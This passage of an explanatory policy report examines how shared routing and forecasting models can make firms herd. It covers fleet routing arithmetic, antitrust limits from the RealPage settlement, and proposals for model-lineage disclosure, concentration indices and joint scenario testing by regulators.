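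The ports could do something similar by dividing the 3,000 free places in proportion to last year's cargo and letting shippers swap or return what they don't need. A new shipper would get nothing unless the port reserved some places. But the FAA can stop a plane from taking off, whereas a port can refuse a ship only once it is on its way or has asked for a berth. Airlines also publish timetables months ahead, while storm diversions aren't scheduled.

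### Routing many vehicles as one fleet

Drivers have no timetable either, and a road authority rarely assigns places on a road. But a company that routes many vehicles can divide them between roads. In the earlier example of the suburb, the ring road always takes 30 minutes and the short road takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 50 cars. Suppliers of routes now have 1,500 cars an hour to divide between the two. If drivers choose for themselves, 1,000 take the short road and every trip takes 30 minutes. The average trip is shortest, at 26.7 minutes, when only 500 take the short road. Somebody would have to persuade the other 1,000 drivers to accept a trip ten minutes longer than those 500 get.

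If an app sends drivers round the ring road only when this adds at most three minutes to their trip, 650 take it, the short road takes 27 minutes and the average trip takes 28.3 minutes. This achieves half of the possible reduction in average trip time, with detours less than a third as long as the full reduction would require. Google's field trial in ten cities relied on similarly small detours.

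The company's share of the traffic matters as much as the size of the detour. Suppose it routes its fleet to minimise the fleet's average time, while everyone else takes the faster road.

| Fleet's share of traffic | Cars on the short road | Average trip, fleet | Average trip, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – | 30 min |
| One third | 1,000 | 30 min | 30 min |
| One half | 875 | 29.6 min | 27.5 min |
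| Two thirds | 750 | 28.8 min | 25 min |
| All | 500 | 26.7 min | – |

A fleet with less than a third of the traffic does not improve traffic, because whenever it takes cars off the short road, independent drivers on the ring road move over to replace them. This continues until no independent drivers are left on the ring road. Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, gave a general condition under which a fleet must reach a minimum size to have an effect. In their example of three parallel roads, the minimum was about 25 percent. They also proved that, under some assumptions about travel times, a larger fleet never increases the total delay on parallel roads. They could not extend the proof to other networks, and they cite earlier work showing that a fleet can make traffic less efficient when there are several origins and destinations,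 as there are in any city.

The last two columns show that once the fleet is large enough to help, drivers outside it gain more than drivers inside it. This is a commercial problem because a company that tells its customers to take the ring road helps its rivals' customers more than its own.

### Whether one dominant router would be better than several

One way to solve that problem is for a single company to route every driver. The company would then have a reason to avoid congestion, because all the delays it caused would fall on its own customers. By this argument, a more concentrated routing market could reduce crowding, contrary to the usual worry about monoculture. To test this on the same roads, suppose all 1,500 drivers are split equally among several companies, each of which minimises the total travel time of its own customers.

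| Number of companies | Cars on the short road | Average trip | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 26.7 min | 100% |
| 2 | 667 | 27.0 min | 89% |
| 3 | 750 | 27.5 min | 75% |
| 10 | 909 | 28.9 min | 33% |

*N* companies achieve 4*N*/(*N* + 1)² of the possible saving, so one company achieves all of it and two achieve eight-ninths. It matters far more whether the companies count the delay their customers cause one another. If they all recommend the fastest road, as navigation apps mostly do, the average trip takes 30 minutes whether there is one company or ten.

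These figures assume that each company knows how many cars the others are sending. If it knows only how many they sent last time, the companies can start an oscillation of their own. When the others together send two more cars to the short road, a company's best reply is to send one fewer. With two companies the corrections shrink at each step, with three they stay the same size, and with four or more they grow. For example, four companies would be in balance if each sent 200 cars, but if each starts at 220, each next sends 170, then 245. Companies that exchanged their planned numbers could work through these corrections before any car moved. Several routers that each count their own effect therefore need to share plans, unlike a single router.

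A single routing company would still have to aim for the best outcome for all its customers together. Toso and colleagues assume that an operator tries to keep average travel time low to attract and keep users. But a company without rivals has less reason to worry about losing users, and may prefer to send them past shops that pay for advertising. Drivers would also have to follow its advice. If the company rotates customers through the slow road, each averages 26.7 minutes rather than 30, but a driver assigned the slow road could still save time that day by ignoring the advice. Compliance is much less of a problem in freight, where a parcel company can order its own vans onto the ring road.

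Computation also limits coordination. In *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation*, Zhou and Han (2025) built CityNav, in which one language-model agent spreads traffic between the regions of a city and other agents choose the roads within each region. They trained the agents on a mix of two rewards, one for the speed of the individual vehicle and one for travel times across the regions on its route. CityNav then routed 2 percent of the trips in simulated cities.

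In New York, 2,952 of the routed vehicles reached their destinations with CityNav, compared with 778 for the best of nine other methods. When one central agent made all the decisions, only 493 arrived. On the small network of Manhattan's Upper East Side, all 40 routed vehicles arrived under every method, and several other methods were faster than CityNav. Coordination seems to have helped where the network was large and jammed. The jam in New York was extreme, however. The routed vehicles were two percent of the city's trips, or roughly 20,800, so even with CityNav only about one in seven arrived before the simulation ended. The counts also appear to leave out the other 98 percent of drivers, who may have gained or lost.

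Public authorities could act as coordinator, a role no company wants. In SOCRATES 2.0, a European project of the late 2010s and early 2020s, road authorities and companies including TomTom and BMW tested joint traffic management in Amsterdam, Antwerp, Copenhagen and Munich. They aimed to build a common picture of the traffic, agree on a response and send matching advice through roadside signs and in-car services. Since January 2025, EU rules on real-time traffic information have also required road authorities to make the digital traffic data they hold available to navigation services in a standard format. The data help services avoid closed roads, but companies still need an agreement or an instruction to decide which drivers should take the slower of two open roads.

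### What competition law allows rivals to share

Agreements between rivals are legally risky. In a well-known recent case, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the suit. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), competing landlords gave RealPage confidential records of applications, leases and renewals, and the software used each landlord's records to price its rivals' flats as well as its own. The department objected that landlords are more likely to compete for tenants when they can't see one another's private data.

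The settlement of November 2025 separates running the software from training it:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use the owner's own data and public data, but, with narrow exceptions, no confidential data from rivals.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- If a building has too little history, the software may borrow data from elsewhere, but it may not use the same borrowed data for competing owners in one metropolitan area.
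- RealPage may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation.

*RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May. The settlement required no admission of wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continued, according to WSOC-TV. In the renters' separate class action, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The Justice Department is still settling with individual landlords, so there is no trial judgment from which other industries could learn which conduct is lawful.

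If these terms applied to the ten shippers, all ten could still ask one model, trained on last year's cargo records, for the best port. But the model could not take the first shipper's confidential booking into account when it answered the second, even though knowing the shippers' plans could keep it from crowding the port.

The limits on RealPage bind only that company, and the Justice Department says that the right limits depend on the industry and the facts. Sharing bookings among shippers has a more innocent purpose than sharing rent data among landlords, because shippers gain by going to different ports, while landlords gain when their rents rise together. Shipping lines that show one another their capacity plans, however, could use them to avoid a queue or to withhold space and raise freight rates, and the data would look the same in both cases.

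A retailer takes less risk sharing sales data with its own supplier than with a rival, though the supplier could cause trouble by passing one retailer's plans on to another. The snack manufacturer and the grocer in Weisz and colleagues' study still signed agreements to comply with competition law and had a neutral company run the forecasts.

Public information is safer too. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge, data are public if the general public can readily get them, and a paid subscription does not by itself make them confidential. By analogy, posted queue lengths and port closures should be acceptable. Critics think this standard is too generous when a model's output is a price. One of them, quoted by Common Dreams, said of the RealPage settlement that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

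How firms come to share a model also matters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that the proposed settlement with another landlord, Pinnacle, would bar the company from agreeing with a competitor to use a particular pricing product. That clause does not cover firms that pick the same product independently. Rivals who wanted more variety would also have to be careful, because a pact to use different models is still an agreement between competitors, although it is harder to see how such a pact would raise prices.

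Old or pooled figures had clearer protection until 2023, when US antitrust agencies withdrew a "safety zone" for health care surveys that firms in other industries also relied on. To qualify, a third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine at least five providers, none of them with more than a quarter of the total. Three-month-old data would be useless after a storm, so firms that want to coordinate a diversion need someone neutral, such as a port authority, to collect current bookings and publish only the total. Each shipper can then see how full the port is while learning little about any one rival if ten shippers take part, but if there are only two, each can subtract its own cargo from the total to find the other's.

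## Disclosing which models firms rely on

Asking firms to disclose model lineage, the record of which base model, version, training data and provider a deployed model comes from, could help others anticipate herding before it starts. A port authority that counts bookings can detect crowding only once it has begun. If it knew that six of the ten shippers take their routes from products built on one model, it could expect those six to move together before any of them had booked. Disclosure does not itself change any firm's routes or orders, so it reduces swings only if someone acts on the information.

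### What a lineage record would contain

The nearest thing to a template comes from finance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial regulators. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, lists what a bank or insurer can record about each use of AI. The list includes the underlying model, whether the firm built or bought it, the data it reads in use, any fine-tuning (further training on a firm's own material), and the other models and suppliers it depends on. It leaves out the share of the firm's decisions that the model drives, which matters a great deal for herding. An entry for an invented grocery chain might look like this:

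| Item | Example entry | What an authority learns |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Model A, version 2.1, since March | Which firms may share its mistakes |
| Providers | The company that trained it and the one that sells the forecasts | Whose update could change many firms' orders at once |
| Training | Fine-tuned by the seller on 40 retailers' sales | Whether customers' copies differ |
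| Live inputs | Own sales, a weather feed, an index of consumer confidence | Which outside news reaches several firms together |
| Share of decisions | 70 percent of order volume goes out as recommended | How much of an error reaches suppliers |

Without the last item, a list of users can badly overstate a model's influence. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a UK survey in which financial firms rated only about 12 percent of their uses of foundation models as highly material. The record would also need to include planning times and cut-offs, which can make firms act at the same time whatever models they use.

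### A concentration index over base models

Suppose five forecasting products each set a fifth of an industry's orders. The sum of their squared shares, *H* in Belgaid's fertilizer model, is 0.20. If lineage records show that three of the products run on Model A, one on Model B and one on Model C, the shares by model are 60, 20 and 20 percent. *H* rises to 0.44, equivalent to about 2.3 models with equal shares.

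Under Belgaid's formula, if 100 retailers each have a forecast error variance of *s*², and those using the same model share a quarter of it, the variance of the average error across all 100 is 0.0575*s*² when *H* is 0.20 and 0.1175*s*² when *H* is 0.44. An authority that counted products instead of base models would understate the variance by about half.

The share of decisions that follow the models' recommendations can change the index just as much. If buyers override half of the recommendations from the three A-based products and none from the other two, Model A drives 30 percent of orders and the other two models drive 20 percent each. If the people who set the remaining 30 percent decide independently, *H* falls to 0.17.

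Published figures put limits on such an index for UK finance. In surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that the FSB cites, the top three model providers accounted for 18 percent of firms' mentions of providers in 2022 and 44 percent in 2024. No matter how the other providers divide the rest, *H* was at most 0.06 in 2022 and between 0.065 and 0.19 in 2024, so concentration rose. But the surveys counted mentions of companies, and a company that many firms name may influence few of their decisions.

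The index treats the errors of different base models as uncorrelated. If the common errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the formula needs *H* + ρ(1 − *H*) in place of *H*. At ρ = 0.9, about the level that Das and colleagues found between time-series foundation models, an *H* of 0.20 becomes 0.92 and an *H* of 0.44 becomes 0.94. The index more than doubles between these two cases, but the common part of the error grows by less than 3 percent, so a regulator who broke up Model A's share because of a high index would barely reduce the common error.

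The index can also overstate the risk of herding. Retailers who run the same model only on their own sales histories may have very little forecast error in common, even when *H* is 1. An industry-wide figure can also understate concentration among the firms likely to herd. If five models have equal shares of a country's shippers, *H* is 0.20, but all ten shippers bound for the closed port might use the same model.

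Experiments also suggest that a model's lineage is an unreliable guide to its behaviour. Sharing a provider did not predict correlated trading among Ross and colleagues' few same-company pairs, and GPT-6 Sol followed nearly the same rule as two Gemini models from a rival company. Kim and colleagues did find a company effect in a much larger sample. Shared lineage is therefore a reason to look more closely at a group of firms, but weak evidence that they will move together.

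### Giving every system the same inputs

An authority could instead measure co-movement directly by feeding the same inputs to the systems that firms use. Ross and colleagues did this on a small scale, with seven models each answering 64 scenarios five times, for a total of 2,240 answers. They fit each model's normal response on one set of scenarios and measure what that response leaves unexplained on another.

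A neutral tester might write 400 scenarios for the ten shippers, each made up of port closures, queue reports and weather warnings, a few of them false. Each shipper would connect a copy of its working system, with its own instructions, cut-offs and booking limits, to a feed of these invented reports. For each scenario, the tester would compare the total number of containers heading for each port with the port's capacity. The main result would be the share of scenarios in which at least one port overflows.

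A test at a port has to count each shipper's whole response, including the justified part that Ross and colleagues set aside, because ten shippers who all sensibly avoid a closed port can still send 5,000 containers to the next one. The Ross method makes more sense for retailers' orders, where the tester can remove the response to real changes in sales and correlate what is left.

Averaging several answers from each system, as Ross and colleagues did, would also hide any randomization. Suppose each of ten systems sends its cargo to one of two ports by an independent coin flip. Averaging many answers would make all ten look identical, with half the cargo going to each port in every scenario. The tester should therefore draw one answer from each system, add up the answers, and repeat.

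The number of scenarios needed depends on the precision the authority wants. If the scenarios are independent, a measured correlation of 0.3 from 64 of them is consistent with a true value between about 0.06 and 0.51. With 400 scenarios, the range narrows to between 0.21 and 0.39. For the supplier with 100 retailers whose forecast revisions add 10 units to a typical order, the 64-scenario range implies a swing in total orders of 4.1 to 7.8 percent of the mean, and the 400-scenario range implies 5.6 to 7.0 percent.

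Five rounds of 400 scenarios for ten systems produce 20,000 answers, which would cost $2,000 in computing at an assumed ten cents each. This cost grows only in proportion to the number of systems, because comparing the answers afterwards is arithmetic. Labour would cost far more, since someone has to write believable scenarios and every firm needs a test copy that cannot place a real booking. All of this has to be repeated after a major update.

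The test has several blind spots:

- It hands every system the same inputs, so it can't show whether the firms would receive the same news at the same time in practice. The lineage record's list of live inputs helps here.
- It measures recommendations. A logistics manager who would have overruled the software does not appear in the results.
- Small details of the set-up, such as a shared identifier, can create or hide a crowd, so the tester has to reproduce the way they reach each system.
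- Nobody can write a scenario for a crisis they haven't imagined.

A single round of answers also cannot show whether the systems would oscillate. To test for that, the tester would update the queue report with the first round of bookings, send it to the systems after a realistic delay, and repeat the process for ten or twenty rounds. Dividing the systems' combined change in bookings by the gap reported to them would give an estimate of their response strength, which the authority could compare with the limit for that delay.

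No regulator seems to run anything like this yet. The FSB's October 2025 report says that direct indicators, such as a measure of interactions between AI models or the results of stress tests, are "not currently available". The FSB's June 2026 draft encourages financial firms to explore joint scenario tests with their AI suppliers, and one of those tests could cover herding.

### What the rules already require

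Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, in force for new models since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give a shorter version to businesses that build the model into their own products. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The information needed to start a lineage record therefore often exists already. But these duties apply to the model's provider, and they don't require a retailer to disclose which model sets its orders. The Act's closest measure of reliance is the number of business users, which is one of its criteria for systemic risk.

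Many forecasting models probably fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose mainly if it can generate language, images or video, while models such as Chronos and TimesFM produce numbers.

Financial firms in the EU have a second duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They must keep a register of all their contracts for technology services, including who supplies each service, whether it supports a critical function and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors used these registers to name 19 critical suppliers, which they now oversee directly, though this oversight concerns outages and security. The registers also miss some models. A bank that downloads an open-weight model for free signs no contract with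 a supplier, and the FSB notes that pre-trained models often come without a formal contractual relationship.

The FSB's October 2025 report, which is advisory, suggests that regulators count how many institutions use each widely used pre-trained model and keep registers of critical AI services. Current monitoring falls well short of this. Of the 28 authorities that answered the FSB's survey, only a few gathered data on market correlations linked to AI, fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Firms also differ in how they report a bought model that they have modified, with some calling it "third-party" and others "internally developed". If two of the three A-based products in the earlier example were reported as in-house models, the index would again be 0.20.

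The June 2026 draft asks each institution to document its exposure to AI suppliers and to prepare an exit, perhaps to another supplier. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version came out on 15 October with 12 voluntary practices, after revisions in areas including documentation, transparency and third-party risk. An exit plan protects a single bank against an outage but does little about banks making the same mistake while the service is working normally. AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation* raised this gap when it called concentration an "epistemic risk, not only a supply-chain risk". Exit plans could even send many banks to the same supplier. If 60 banks leave a failed supplier on the same morning and 50 of them have named the same replacement, that replacement has to absorb 50 new customers. A useful register would therefore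 list fallback suppliers as well.

Logistics and navigation companies have no equivalent of the financial register under these rules. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires larger transport and courier companies to manage security risks from their suppliers, but it doesn't require them to disclose which model plans their routes. The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, which would not normally cover an app that suggests routes to drivers.

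### Establishing lineage that nobody has declared

Firms often don't know enough to fill in the record accurately. The FSB's June draft describes banks with limited knowledge of their suppliers' training data and models. Some of these banks watch release notes to catch AI features they never approved.

An inspector with access to a model's files can check whether it derives from a known base model by comparing their parameters. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only a little, so a derivative stays much closer to its base model than two separately trained models are to each other. Someone who wants to hide the connection can reorder the network's internal units without changing its answers. This defeats a simple comparison, so the inspector has to align the two networks first.

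An inspector who sees only a service's answers can look for mistakes characteristic of a particular model. TimesFM-2.5 predicted a fall to 98 for Ebrahim and colleagues' levelled-off series, so an unlabelled forecasting service that made the same prediction would probably be running that model. One match could be luck, but matches on several dozen odd series are unlikely to be chance. The test could miss a model that the seller has fine-tuned enough to remove its quirks.

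Language models allow a similar check. Suppose a hidden model and a suspected parent both get the same 200 multiple-choice questions wrong, and pick the same wrong answer on 160 of them. At the average rate that Kim and colleagues found on the larger leaderboard, two models would match on about 84, give or take 7. Some unrelated pairs agree more than average, so it is fairer to compare against the most similar pair that the inspector knows to be unrelated. The check also can't show whether the hidden model was built from the parent's parameters or only trained on its answers, since either could lead to similar mistakes, but this distinction hardly matters for predicting herding.

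Outages are a third kind of evidence. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the spread between buying and selling prices. A manufacturer could check its own orders in the same way. If orders from 30 retailers all turn unusually plain while Model A is down, those retailers probably depend on it. This works only for models that run on the provider's servers, and the manufacturer may wait a long time for a useful outage.

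### Secrecy, stale records and who would act

Firms have reasons to keep their choice of model private, and providers guard their training data. The June draft relies on model cards, short standard descriptions of a model's data, uses and limits, to inform customers without revealing everything. If a provider doesn't disclose enough, the draft suggests extra testing, restricting the model to low-risk uses, or not using it. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its approach based on principles and not to let the practices become prescriptive.

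To calculate a concentration index, though, an authority needs to know only which firms share a model, not which model it is. Providers could attach a code to each base model and pass it down with every product built on it, and the authority would count matching codes. Publishing the full list of firms and their models would be a mistake, because it would help hoaxers work out which false report would move the most firms and help rival sellers who wanted to keep their prices aligned choose the same software.

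Records also go out of date quickly. If firms change base models twice a year on average, at random times, only about 14 percent will have kept the model they reported a year earlier. Reporting each change would work better than an annual form, and the draft already mentions contract clauses that require suppliers to announce changes. Providers of hosted models know which customers are using which version at any moment, so monthly counts from a handful of providers might replace hundreds of forms. However, respondents to the FSB's survey reported that financial regulators often have no authority over those providers.

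Suppose the records are accurate and current. A retailer who learns that 60 percent of its rivals use Model A has little reason to switch, because the supplier has to handle the swings in total orders. Shippers do have a reason to leave a crowded model, but they may all leave at once. If an authority announces that 60 percent of shippers use A and 40 percent use B, and a third of A's users switch to B, then A will have 40 percent and B will have 60. This shift would be slow, because changing software takes months.

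Suppliers could make better use of the information. Suppose the supplier with 100 retailers knows that 60 of them use Model A. If those 60 retailers' orders jump by 20 units each while the other 40 retailers' orders stay flat, the gap is about three times the normal variation, given independent orders with a standard deviation of 32. The supplier then has good reason to suspect a forecast revision and can ask for sales figures before it adds a production shift. A jump of 10 units would be only one and a half times the normal variation, too little to act on in a single week.

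Regulators with the legal power can change a shared setting directly, as Germany's did with the solar cut-offs. If a port authority finds that one routing company is steering six of the ten diverted shippers, it could ask that company to send some of them elsewhere. The two would need to agree on this before the storm, because the company would be sending some of its own customers to a slower port while shippers using a rival's software kept their places at the faster one.
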